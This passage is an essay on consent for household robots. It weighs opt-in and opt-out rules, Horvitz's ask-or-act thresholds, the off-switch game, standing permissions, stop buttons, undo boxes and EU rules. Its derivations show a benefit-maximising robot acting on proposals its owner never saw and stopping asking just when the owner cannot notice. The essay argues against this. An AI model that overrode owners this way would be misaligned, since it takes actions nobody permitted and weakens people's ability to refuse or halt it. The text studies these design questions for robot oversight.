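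The crew's explicit command would have satisfied the opt-in rule. A human colleague might have asked why the crew would want to turn away from the airport, but the computer had no way to detect that the command was ambiguous. A household robot could provide some of that colleague's check by naming the object and the destination before it acts, for example by asking "Papers to the recycling bin?" instead of "Shall I tidy up?", which is easier to misunderstand.

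Even a specific question may get a careless answer. Olson cites a review which found that people deciding under time pressure use less of the available information or consider it less thoroughly. An owner who wants to get back to a caller may say yes just to make the robot stop asking. That owner knows what the robot proposed and has answered clearly, but may not have thought about which papers were on the table.

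Splitting the action into steps would limit the damage from all of these mistakes. Grannen and colleagues describe a user who doesn't fully trust the robot, so he teaches it to reach for an object and to put it in the bag as two separate actions. This lets him check the grip before the robot moves the object. In the kitchen, the robot could gather the papers into a pile after a first yes, then ask again before putting them in the bin. If the first yes was meant for the caller, the papers would still be on the table when the call ended.

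## When a robot should ask, act or hold back

Each extra question makes the papers safer but distracts the owner from the call again. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a method for deciding when a question is worth the interruption. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the software can start the next step of a shared task. Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, offered to help or opened the calendar by itself.

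### Expected utility and the cost of asking

Suppose a program has some evidence $E$ about whether the user has a certain goal $G$, and could take an action $A$ that serves it. The action has one value to the user if they have the goal, $u(A,G)$, and another, usually negative, if they don't, $u(A,\neg G)$. Its expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

$$EU(A \mid E) = P(G \mid E)\,u(A,G) + \bigl(1-P(G \mid E)\bigr)\,u(A,\neg G).$$

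The program does the same calculation for asking and for doing nothing, and picks whichever option scores highest. Each option's score is a straight line when plotted against the probability of the goal, so the best choice changes only where two lines cross. There are usually two such thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the upper one.

For the kitchen robot, let $p$ be the chance that the owner wants a job done, $B$ the benefit of doing it if so, $H$ the harm of doing it if not, and $c$ the inconvenience to the owner of being asked. If the owner always answers correctly, doing nothing has an expected value of 0, asking has an expected value of $pB - c$, and acting has an expected value of $pB - (1-p)H$. Asking is better than doing nothing when $p > c/B$, and acting is better than asking when $p > 1 - c/H$.

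The table uses invented values, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 5.

| Cost of asking | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (owner is idle) | below 5% | 5% to 99% | above 99% |
| 0.3 (owner is reading) | below 30% | 30% to 94% | above 94% |
| 0.9 (owner is on an important call) | below 83% | never | above 83% |

In the last row, a question is such a burden that asking is never the best option, and the two thresholds merge into one at $H/(B+H)$.

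If there is a 90% chance that the owner wants a job done, the robot should ask when the owner is reading but go ahead without asking when the owner is on an important call. A robot that follows this calculation stops asking just when its owner is least able to notice what it is doing.

Greater harm raises the upper threshold. If the harm from wrongly throwing away the papers is 100 instead of 5, the robot needs to be more than 99% sure before it acts unasked, even during the call. Between 90% and 99% it should interrupt, and below 90% it should leave the papers alone. The method can therefore protect valuable things quite well if the robot recognizes them as valuable. A robot that mistakes the owner's only copy of some notes for scrap paper will set $H$ too low.

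### Waiting for a pause

The robot can also wait and ask later. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before turning to their calendar, and used those times to set how long LookOut waited before making an offer. It waited longer for longer messages.

Waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the disruption from asking by more than the harm from the delay. Suppose that asking would subtract 0.9 from the benefit during the call but only 0.05 afterwards, and that leaving the table uncleared until then subtracts 0.02. For the job that the owner wants with a probability of 90%, waiting and then asking is worth $0.9 - 0.05 - 0.02 = 0.83$, while acting at once is worth 0.4. Even a robot designed only to maximize benefit should therefore wait.

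A robot has to recognise a pause before it can wait for one. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* with 42 people who assembled wooden structures in a mock factory, with breaks in between. A robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own construction. It chose its moment at random for a third of the participants. For another third, a hidden person watching through the robot's camera chose the moment, and for the rest, software chose it using cues such as where the participant was looking, their posture and the objects near them.

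| Who chose the moment | Average wait while the person was working | Average wait while the person was idle | Share of interruptions that came during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 17 s | 19 s | 41% |
| Software | 46 s | 10 s | 32% |
| Hidden person | 176 s | 3 s | 4% |

The software was better than chance but far worse than a human observer. Participants still rated its timing and considerateness well above the random robot's. Its median rating was 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the random robot and 9 for the human-timed one. Better timing did not change how many tasks people completed, which Banerjee and colleagues attribute partly to participants being free to ignore the robot. Only human timing significantly reduced the number of requests people ignored.

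A robot at home would have more trouble recognising a pause. In the experiment, "idle" meant that the participant had no assembly task, and half of the participants spent some of their breaks on their phones. Software that learns from such examples might mistake an owner on an important call for someone who is free. Even the two people who took turns choosing when to interrupt disagreed, as one never interrupted a task and the other sometimes did when the participant was finishing.

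People also differ in how much they mind an interruption. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), 32 people each prepared a patient's tray twice in a simulated hospital, with help from a mobile robot. In one round, the robot followed them, offered help whenever they turned or moved, and asked them to look at it while they were talking. In the other, it kept its distance and offered help only at certain points, such as when the participant turned towards it without speaking.

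Participants rated the insistent robot as more intrusive than the restrained one (2.88 compared with 1.91 on a five-point scale), but 14 preferred it, 15 preferred the restrained one and three had no preference. Those who liked the insistent robot found it good company in an unfamiliar place, and some participants felt less supported by the restrained one. The robots spoke about equally often (about 28 and 26 messages per session), so the difference in intrusiveness probably came mostly from when they spoke and how close they stood. Most participants found the robot's closeness unnecessary and invasive, and Hriscu and colleagues conclude that robots need "permission-aware" ways of moving towards people.

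These people were new to the task, and the robot was their only source of help. An owner in their own kitchen needs less company from a robot, so they might value restraint more. But the near-even split means that a designer can't assume interruptions bother everyone equally. The robot would have to learn how much they bother each owner or let the owner set this.

### Why the most beneficial rule need not secure consent

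Horvitz's calculation is about what benefits the user. Another well-known model comes closer to consent because it gives a person the final say. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot considering an action whose value to a human, $U$, it doesn't know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to switch it off or let it continue.

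A human who knows $U$ and chooses rationally will stop the robot exactly when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. That is never less than the value of acting at once, $E[U]$, or of switching off, which is 0. Suppose the action is worth +1 with a probability of 0.9 and −5 with a probability of 0.1. Acting at once is then worth $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, while waiting is worth 0.9, because the human prevents the bad outcomes. A robot that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to let them switch it off.

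Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider humans whose mistakes give the robot less reason to wait. But the human in their game always responds, so leaving the switch alone is a decision to let the robot continue. In the kitchen, an owner may leave the switch alone because they never saw the light.

The following derivation is in neither Horvitz's paper nor *The Off-Switch Game*, but it uses the same kind of reasoning. Let $q$ be the chance that the owner sees a proposal and can answer it. Assume that owners who can answer do so in their own interest, and that they are equally likely to miss good and bad proposals. Only the opt-out robot acts on a missed proposal, so the two rules are worth

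$$V_{\text{out}} = q\,E[\max(U,0)] + (1-q)\,E[U],$$

$$V_{\text{in}} = q\,E[\max(U,0)].$$

The difference is $(1-q)\,E[U]$, so as long as the owner misses some proposals, the opt-out rule is better whenever $E[U]$ is positive. This agrees with the earlier finding that the share of missed proposals doesn't affect which rule is better for a given type of task.

With the numbers from the off-switch example, the two rules compare as follows.

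| Chance that the owner can answer ($q$) | Opt-out | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the last row, the light is broken or nobody is in the room, so the owner has no say. A robot that maximises expected benefit still chooses the opt-out rule. The owner would have refused one job in ten, but in the robot's calculation the other nine outweigh it.

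In this example, the opt-in rule also gives a manufacturer more reason to make the light noticeable. Raising $q$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.9 to the value of an opt-in robot but only 0.5 to that of an opt-out robot. If the robot improves until only one job in a hundred is unwanted, these gains become 0.99 and 0.05. Better guesses therefore leave the manufacturer of an opt-out robot with almost no reason to make sure that owners can see the signal. If waiting before acting reduces the robot's value by more than 0.05, the robot would do better by this measure to skip the proposal.

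One could subtract a penalty $k$ each time the robot acts on a proposal that the owner missed. The opt-out rule would then be better only if $E[U]$ is greater than $k$. A penalty of 0.5 would reverse the result in the example. But this weighs consent against usefulness, so the robot would still override the owner whenever it expected a job to be useful enough.

To make consent a requirement, a designer has to apply it before the calculation. Except in emergencies, the robot would rule out any action that needs the owner's permission and doesn't have it, then choose the most beneficial remaining option. Horvitz's lower threshold would still help it decide between asking and doing nothing. An owner might reasonably accept the opt-out rule for mugs to save time, but the permission would then come from the owner's choice and not from the calculation.

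### Limited questions and wrong guesses in recent systems

Recent research systems mostly aim to be helpful and treat questions as something to limit. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents software that decides each time whether to ask a simulated person a question before helping them. The software first infers what the person is trying to achieve and then which task would help, and it can ask about either. Each question uses up part of a fixed budget.

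Once the budget reaches zero, the software acts on its best guess without asking. He and colleagues describe only two options, acting directly and asking first, so being unsure is never a reason to hold back. A budget could protect a household robot's owner from constant questions, but once it runs out, the robot should hold back when it is unsure. It could, for example, leave the papers on the table until the next day.

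The team tested PACT over several simulated days with ten simulated people in five homes. Versions that could ask generally did better than one that never asked, especially when the robot saw only the first of five tasks and had no written description of it. But asking more did not always make a version more accurate. The versions that best balanced accuracy against the number of questions had learned when to ask, including one trained by rewarding correct help and penalizing questions. The simulated people answered every question, so the tests correspond to $q = 1$ and do not cover owners who miss a question.

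To compare the versions, He and colleagues introduce a measure called clarification utility:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}.$$

This measure can favour a robot that asks too little. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. One that asks at every second step and is right 80% of the time makes half as many mistakes but scores only $0.8/1.5$, or about 0.53. The measure also counts all mistakes equally, so throwing away the papers counts the same as moving the wrong mug.

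A robot that doesn't ask often guesses wrong. Patel and Chernova tested two earlier methods on fixed records and with a simulated resident who adapts. The first method's F1 score fell from 0.634 on the records to 0.216 with the resident, and the second's fell from 0.677 to 0.002. Undoing the second method's actions added about 160 actions for every 100 the resident would have done alone. Once a robot has put a bowl in the wrong place, it faces a situation unlike those it learned from, so its next guess is more likely to be wrong too.

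Patel and Chernova's method, GAP, saved the resident 17.7% of their actions, while a robot with perfect knowledge of the future would have saved 44.4%. GAP acts only when its confidence in a prediction passes a set threshold. It also estimates how acceptable each placement is from whether the resident later builds on it or undoes it, and it won't repeat a placement soon after the resident rejects it. But it acts first and then learns what the resident accepts. The simulated resident could keep, undo or redirect what the robot had done, but could not refuse beforehand.

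GAP's results show how little harm a robot should risk when it acts unasked. With the adaptive resident, 62% of its actions towards the resident's current goal were right, as were 53% of those that prepared for a later goal. At those rates, acting is better than doing nothing only if the harm from a mistake is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a correct action for current goals, and 1.1 times for later ones. The harm could be that small for a mug, but hardly for the papers. These are averages, and a robot could act only on its most confident predictions.

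A robot also needs to judge what the owner knows. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 750 scored episodes over six simulated weeks to test AI models that might control a household robot. It covers 15 skills, including stepping in unasked, dealing with ambiguous instructions, and changing or stopping an action when a request changes. In one example, a resident tying their shoes says "It's raining". If the resident cycles to work and has asked for a rain jacket on such days, the robot should bring it. If they drive and have said they don't need rain gear, it may not need to bring anything.

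The models were generally good at recalling such facts but did worse at reasoning about what a resident had seen or heard earlier. A robot needs that ability to work out whether its owner noticed a pulse of light. Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have a single appropriate outcome, which makes scoring reliable but leaves out cases where one owner would want the robot to ask and another would want it to act without asking.

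### From a quiet cue to an interruption

A robot that begins with a peripheral cue and gets no answer can either interrupt or drop the proposal. The choice should depend on how much harm waiting would cause and whether the action is reversible.

People seem to prefer automatic actions that can be undone. In workshops for *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 20 designers and architects imagined uses for a wall that can change shape, for example to form a shelf. Many wanted the wall to take over minor tasks without being told. Others insisted that the person should start every action, because the wall might guess wrong. Participants accepted automation more readily when its effects were temporary and reversible. This is only suggestive, because they were all aged 24 to 34 and were describing imagined uses, but it fits the calculations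 above, in which a smaller harm makes it easier to justify acting.

The table applies both considerations to a proposal that the owner hasn't answered.

| | Waiting costs little | Waiting could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reverse** | A dirty mug: drop the proposal, or repeat it at the next pause | A pot about to boil over: speak at once, and turn down the heat if nobody responds |
| **Hard to reverse** | Papers for the bin: ask aloud after the call, and leave them alone without a clear yes | A small fire next to the papers: sound an alarm, and put out the fire if nobody else does, even if water ruins the papers |

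In the left-hand column, the robot follows the opt-in rule and never treats silence as consent to act, no matter how many signals it has given.

In the right-hand column, the robot may act without an answer because holding back would do more damage. It acts on presumed consent, so it should do the least that prevents the harm. It may turn down the heat under the soup, for instance, but shouldn't pour the soup away. Similarly, in one of Kim and colleagues' safety episodes, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for some. A refusal alone would leave the cup within the child's reach, so the robot passes only if it also moves the cup away. An adult who objects can easily put the cup back.

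A robot that escalates only some proposals also interrupts its owner much less often than one that escalates every time. If only one of ten daily proposals concerns something the owner could lose for good, the robot needs to speak about that one instead of up to ten. The drawback is that the owner will often finish a call and find the mug still there.

Gonzalez and colleagues discuss signals at the quiet end of this scale. In a second study, 12 people asked the wall for shelves for coloured blocks, while a hidden operator controlled it. The wall often took a moment to respond, and participants suggested that subtle changes in lighting could show it was still paying attention. One person wanted it to begin moving slowly to show that it was following them. Another flinched when a shelf came out abruptly. A household robot could likewise start slowly so that its movement warns people.

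These cues would show that the wall had registered a request, but they wouldn't explain an action that nobody had requested. Gonzalez and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how people would prefer such environments to make their intentions clear. They suggest that a robotic wall could offer help when it is confident about what a person wants and wait for explicit commands when it isn't. This is more cautious than Horvitz's method, in which a system acts when its confidence is high and asks when its confidence is moderate.

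### Answers that take little effort

The burden of a question, $c$, includes the effort of answering it. If the owner can reply with a nod or a touch, $c$ falls and asking becomes worthwhile in more situations. Horvitz's upper threshold, $1 - c/H$, also rises, so the robot should act without asking in fewer cases.

*Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025) describes software for augmented-reality headsets, which overlay information on the wearer's view. The software suggests something useful, such as a dish on a restaurant menu, and chooses how the wearer can reply, depending on the situation. For example, someone whose hands are busy cooking can nod, while others can give a thumbs-up or use their gaze. Ten people compared the software with a voice assistant and rated its mental demand at 21.1 out of 100 and the voice assistant's at 65.0.

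However, each exchange took 28.5 seconds instead of 16.4, because the software made a suggestion and the person then confirmed it. Participants still preferred it, rating it 6.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.8. The software also spared people from thinking up a question, so the lower mental demand can't be attributed to the nods alone. A headset puts the suggestion directly in front of the wearer's eyes, whereas a robot's owner may be looking elsewhere.

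The best kind of reply for a household robot to accept also depends on what the owner is doing. When the owner is on the phone, their words and nods may be meant for the caller, but they probably have a hand free to gesture to the robot.

Hand gestures can also be ambiguous. Participants in Gonzalez and colleagues' second study sometimes gave the wall a thumbs-up when it had done the right thing, or held up a fist or an open palm to stop it. But an outstretched arm with the palm facing the wall could mean that a moving shelf should stop, an empty shelf should go back into the wall, a new shelf should appear near the hand, or a low shelf should rise towards the arm. The human operator could tell these meanings apart because they knew what the participant was trying to do.

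A robot can interpret a gesture more easily just after making a proposal, because any answer would be about that proposal. If it has lifted some papers and the owner raises a palm, "stop" is by far the most likely meaning. The gesture is less clear if the robot has asked an open question such as "Where should these go?"

Touch is usually less ambiguous. In the last stage of the wall study, when participants could use any method they liked, nine of the 12 used touch for at least a quarter of their actions. An owner could push the robot's arm away from the papers to refuse, or tap it to agree. But the robot has to be within reach, and most participants in the hospital study disliked having a robot so close. The robot could stop at the other side of the table and let the owner reach out.

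The robot can also require clearer evidence for a yes than for a no. If it mistakes a wave to the caller for a refusal, the mug stays on the table a little longer, but if it mistakes the wave for agreement, the papers may be gone. It should therefore treat almost any gesture towards itself or the papers as a no, and accept only an unmistakable sign as a yes.

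## Stopping, undoing and permitting in advance

A robot that accepts only an unmistakable yes will leave many welcome jobs undone while its owner is on the phone. The owner can allow some of these jobs through a *standing permission*, which is consent in advance to a kind of action under stated conditions. If the owner decides on Sunday that the robot may always clear mugs, it may clear them on Tuesday whether or not the owner notices the light.

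### Permission in advance

Owners of household robots already use schedules to limit when a robot may work and lists of permitted actions to limit what it may do. Many robot vacuums also let the owner draw a no-go zone on a map in an app. This is a refusal in advance, and it is fairly dependable because the robot only has to know its own location. A zone around the owner's desk protects every paper there, including any that the robot would have mistaken for rubbish. But the papers lose this protection when the owner carries them to the kitchen table, outside the zone.

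Permission for a kind of action is harder to word. "Keep the kitchen tidy" lets the robot decide whether papers are untidy, a decision the owner may want to make. "Put mugs and plates from the kitchen table in the dishwasher after nine in the evening" specifies the objects, the place, the destination and the time. Valid consent has to be informed, and an owner who chose the second wording knows much better what they have agreed to.

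The owner must also be able to withdraw a permission at any time, with no more effort than it took to give, even while the robot is holding the mug. Owners can't withdraw a permission they have forgotten, though it normally stays in force. An owner who ticked 20 boxes during setup and remembers five has no practical way to withdraw the other 15. A robot could keep all its permissions in one short list and mention the relevant one when it acts: "Clearing the mugs, as you asked in March."

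A broad standing permission can lead to more unwanted actions than the opt-out rule. In the earlier example of ten proposals a day, a tenth of them unwanted, the opt-in robot left about 5.1 wanted jobs undone every day. If standing permission covers seven of the ten, only three still need an answer, and the number left undone falls to about 1.5. But the robot does the other seven without giving the owner a chance to refuse. If a tenth of those are unwanted, it does about five unwanted things a week, compared with four under the opt-out rule. The owner has consented to these five, so they don't wrong the owner, but they are still a nuisance. If only one in a hundred is unwanted, the robot does one unwanted thing every two weeks. Standing permission therefore suits jobs that the owner almost always wants, such as clearing dirty mugs.

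Even a well-chosen permission goes out of date. The owner may start working at the kitchen table in the evenings, or start keeping pens in a mug, or the manufacturer may update the robot's software. Suppose, for illustration, that in any month there is a 2% chance that a change in habits makes a given permission wrong, a 2% chance that a change in the household's objects does so, and a 1% chance that a software change does. If these are independent, the chance that the permission still fits after $n$ months is

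$$(0.98 \times 0.98 \times 0.99)^n \approx 0.951^n,$$

which is about 90% after two months and 55% after a year.

Renewing 20 permissions every two months would take 120 questions a year, far fewer than the 3,650 proposals a robot makes at ten a day. However, an owner who gets 20 questions at once may approve them all without reading them. It would be better to ask about one permission when there is reason to doubt it, for example after the owner has twice taken a mug back out of the dishwasher.

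Software changes need the most care because the owner can't see them. Suppose the owner lets the robot throw away "rubbish" when its software counts only cans and wrappers as rubbish, and an update later adds loose paper. The wording of the permission is the same, but it now covers the owner's notes. If an update widens what a permission covers, the robot should keep to the old limits until the owner agrees to the new ones.

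### Stopping the robot

The owner can withdraw permission during a task only if the robot can stop. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya recommend a simple and reliable way to shut a robot down, in case it malfunctions or the user no longer wants it. They note that the humanoid Pepper has its emergency button on its back, just below the neck, while Tiago, a wheeled robot with an arm, has one on its base. An owner on the phone could not easily reach behind Pepper from across the kitchen table or bend down to Tiago's base.

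Voice and touch are quicker. A tug on the papers, for example, should be enough to make the robot let go. HRI Value Compass reports that people in one study of rules for care robots rejected physical restraint outright, although they accepted repeated prompts such as reminders to take medicine. A robot that kept its grip on the papers would also be using force against its owner, if only slightly.

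None of these controls helps an owner who hasn't noticed that the robot is doing anything. The owner can avoid this problem by stopping the robot beforehand, for example by pressing a pause button before making a call. The robot could also pause automatically whenever its owner's phone is in use. That would leave the mug on the table, but the owner wouldn't have to watch for anything.

A robot that is holding something can't always stop safely by cutting its power, because its arm may sag or its gripper may open and spill hot coffee. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires that nothing a machine is holding should fall, and that an emergency stop should halt the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Normally the machine must cut the power to its motors after stopping, but manufacturers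 may provide a stop that leaves the power on, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stop.

A safe stop can still have the wrong result. If the robot is already holding the papers over the bin, opening the gripper drops them in, which is what the owner was trying to prevent. The robot should therefore freeze with the papers in its grip and wait. "Put them back" is a separate command, and the robot should be able to carry it out from wherever it stopped.

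Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. But after an ordinary stop, a machine in automatic mode may restart on its own if this creates no hazard. Clearing a table is rarely hazardous, so a robot could comply with the regulation and still go back to the papers as soon as its owner returned to the call. To respect the owner's refusal, the robot would have to treat a stop as withdrawing permission for that task until the owner gives it again.

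An owner in another room needs a remote control, such as a phone app. Where relevant, the European Union requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The only commands the supervisor can give through it are to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see the working area, directly or indirectly. At home, the app could show live video next to the stop button.

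The app may also lose its connection. The regulation requires that a failed wireless link not lead to a hazardous situation, but this wouldn't prevent a robot from throwing papers away while the app's stop button doesn't work, since no one is in danger. A stricter rule, which requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a specified time, would suit this case better. A household robot could apply the same rule to any action that is hard to reverse, and put off all disposal while the app is disconnected.

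### Undoing what the robot has done

If the owner has neither permitted nor stopped an action, the robot can still make it easy to reverse. A slow first movement, such as taking 20 seconds to lift the papers, gives the owner time to say "stop", but only if the owner is watching.

The robot could also put the papers in a box and hold them there for a set time instead of throwing them away. How long it should wait depends on how soon people miss their belongings. Suppose the time until the owner looks for the papers follows an exponential distribution with an average of $\tau$ days. If the robot empties the box after $T$ days, the owner gets the papers back with probability

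$$1 - e^{-T/\tau}.$$

If owners take a week on average to look for a discarded paper, a box that the robot empties after 7 days saves 63% of such papers. Waiting 14 days saves 86%, and waiting 30 days saves about 99%. But an owner may not look for a receipt until the next tax return, 11 months later, when even the 30-day box will have been emptied.

A notice after the event can shorten the delay, because the owner doesn't have to notice first that the papers are gone. When the call ends, the robot could send a photograph of the papers and tell the owner which box they are in. Unlike a pulse of light, the message stays until the owner has time to read it. Owners will still overlook some messages, so papers are safest in a box that the robot never empties without the owner's explicit approval. The opt-in rule then applies to emptying the box, the only step that the robot can't reverse, and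 the robot can still clear the table.

An activity log helps owners who discover a problem later. It could record what the robot moved, from where to where, when, and under which permission. An owner looking for a missing receipt could search the log, and an owner who keeps finding the same mistake in it would know which permission to change. A photograph of the table before the robot cleared it would make it easier to put the papers back in order. But a photograph could expose private letters, so the robot should store it in the home and delete it once the owner no longer needs it.

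Reversing an action doesn't make it consensual. Suppose the owner finishes the call, reads the message and has the papers back on the table within two minutes. The harm is small, but the robot still took the papers without permission, and the owner can't consent afterwards. The owner also has to retrieve them. If a manufacturer relied on undoing for everything, owners would have to do this kind of work every time they wanted to refuse.

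Being able to undo a robot's action can support consent indirectly, by making standing permission less risky to give. An owner who would never let a robot throw away loose papers might let it move them to a box. The owner has then consented to the move, and can take back any papers the robot moved by mistake.

Some harms remain whatever the robot does afterwards:

- **Privacy.** A robot may have to photograph a letter to judge whether it is rubbish. If a remote operator sees a medical result in the picture, returning the letter to the table doesn't make the operator forget it.
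- **Breakage.** An owner can glue a broken mug, but it may never hold coffee again.
- **Spoiled food.** Leftover soup doesn't survive two weeks in a holding box, and milk that the robot has put in a cupboard may go off before anyone reads the log.
- **Lost time.** If the caller asks for a figure that is in the papers, the owner needs them at that moment. Getting them back after the call is too late.

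A robot should therefore ask before doing any of these things, or leave them alone, unless it already has a specific permission.

### Controls on current products

Household robots available to buy or order in 2026 rely mainly on permission in advance. The table compares the controls that three companies describe and the decisions those controls leave to the robot.

| Robot | What the owner can settle in advance | What the robot still has to judge |
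|---|---|---|
| iRobot's floor cleaners | A start time, or a start whenever the owner leaves home | How to clean the floor |
| Roborock's Saros Z70 | Whether the arm works at all, which objects it may touch and where it puts them | Whether the thing on the floor is one of those objects |
| 1X's NEO | A list of chores and a schedule | Which objects a chore such as tidying involves, and where they belong |

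The Saros Z70 has the most specific permissions of the three, although its arm can lift only small, light things. NEO can handle far more of a household's belongings, but an owner who permits "tidying" has agreed to something much less specific. A fixed schedule is more acceptable for a floor cleaner, because people are unlikely to misunderstand what it will do.

An owner can press the stop button on the Saros Z70 or revoke the arm's permission altogether by switching it off in the app. The owner can also choose where the arm puts things, which makes mistakes easier to undo because the owner knows where to look. For example, an owner worried about crumpled notes could have the arm put balls of paper in a storage box, then check the box before emptying it. NEO's lights show when a remote operator is connected, which helps with privacy but doesn't limit what the robot may touch.

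### What the official rules require

Official rules for household robots are mostly about preventing injury. As of December 2026, neither the European Union's Machinery Regulation nor its AI Act requires a household robot to get its owner's consent before taking a particular action, such as throwing away papers. The main international standard, ISO 13482, is also about physical safety.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, a category that the kitchen robot would fit. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is replacing it with *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The new standard covers service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots, and includes requirements for physical contact between robots and people. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025,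 and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026. Such standards are voluntary in themselves, but manufacturers often use them to show that they have met legal safety requirements.

The Machinery Regulation is binding law, but it does not yet apply to new products. The *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), by Pilz, a maker of machine-safety equipment, gives 20 January 2027 as the date it becomes mandatory. Until then, manufacturers follow the 2006 directive it replaces.

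It is unclear which household robots the regulation will cover. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the European Union's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment, which probably rules out most robot vacuums. The exclusion does not apply to electrically operated furniture, so a home version of the wheeled office partition could be covered. Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation* includes service robots and robotic lawnmowers, but this is a compliance website's interpretation, not an official ruling. Whether the regulation covers a humanoid such as NEO may depend on whether it counts as a household appliance.

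Official guidance hasn't settled such questions yet. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission's expert group approved four draft chapters on 5 November 2026, but the notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished. Even when finished, the guide will not be legally binding.

The Machinery Regulation comes close to requiring the robots it covers to propose their actions, though they don't have to wait for an answer. Where relevant, a machine that learns and acts with some autonomy must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". A pulse of light alone is unlikely to satisfy this requirement. The same list of design principles includes avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is a reason not to make owners watch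 for a light.

The European Union also has a rule that resembles a veto window. If neither the operator nor the machine can check that nobody is in danger before the machine starts, the machine must give a warning by sound or light. People at risk must then have time to get away or prevent the start. This opt-out rule is meant to protect people's physical safety, not their control over their belongings.

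Autonomous machines must also stay within their "defined task and movement space". This resembles a standing permission, though a manufacturer could define the task as broadly as "household tidying". The regulation also requires manufacturers to keep records of safety-related decisions for a year. These records serve only to show national authorities that the machine complies, so an owner looking for missing papers has no right to them under this rule.

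The AI Act comes closer to giving people an override. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The rule applies only to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in July, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

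That law also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Robots covered by the radio equipment rules remain directly subject to the AI Act, but only if their AI counts as high-risk.

Software that chooses what to tidy may well not count as a safety component. The European Union says that AI has no safety function if it is only for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. It can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that keeps a robot's arm away from a child would therefore be much more likely to count than software that decides whether some papers are rubbish.

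Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human approval before action in one situation. When a high-risk system remotely identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive the two-person check for some police and border work. The EU included this opt-in rule because it considered a mistake serious enough to require one, but the Act has no such rule for a robot that handles people's belongings at home.

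## Homes with several people and differing abilities

So far, the example has involved one adult in a kitchen who owns both the robot and the papers and is physically able to notice the robot's light and respond to it. Suppose instead that the papers belong to Maya, who is on a call in the next room. Her partner Tom, who set up the robot and holds its account, is at work. Their guest Ruth is the only person who sees the light, and she says nothing.

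### Whose permission counts

The household could choose among four rules about whose answer matters.

| Rule | What happens to Maya's papers | What the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The account holder decides | Tom's settings decide, whatever Maya wants | Tom can't give permission for things that aren't his |
| The owner of the object decides | They stay on the table until Maya answers | The robot has to know whose papers they are |
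| The person present decides | Ruth decides, and under the opt-out rule her silence is enough | Ruth has no right to give the papers away and doesn't know if Maya needs them |
| Anyone may veto | Ruth can save them, but under the opt-out rule they go if she stays silent | Maya may never get a say, and one person can block what another wants |

The account-holder rule is the easiest to build because the app already knows who set up the robot, but the buyer isn't always the main user. *Is it always watching?* (2025), an interview study about privacy and household robots, distinguishes buying a robot for oneself, a child, an older adult or the whole household. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a paper on family healthcare robots, warns that one person's commands may interfere with another's. It also cites concerns that an abuser could use a robot to control or harm someone at home. Under the account-holder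 rule, an abuser who held the account would have complete control of the robot. People who share devices often want finer distinctions. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026) cites research in which people sharing a computer allowed different access depending on whether they were present.

Asking the owner of the object fits the earlier account of consent best, since only Maya is normally free to throw away her papers. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot that learns who owns what. In a demonstration, it refused when one person told it to throw away another's object, but obeyed when the person giving the order claimed to be the object's only owner. Ruth could get rid of Maya's papers the same way if she claimed they were hers, whether she was lying or mistaken.

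The robot also needs a threshold for how sure it must be before it obeys a rule. If Tan and colleagues' system is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to someone, it leaves the wallet alone only if the user has set that threshold below 75%. The system allows anything that no rule forbids, so it may fail to protect someone's belongings when it is unsure about ownership.

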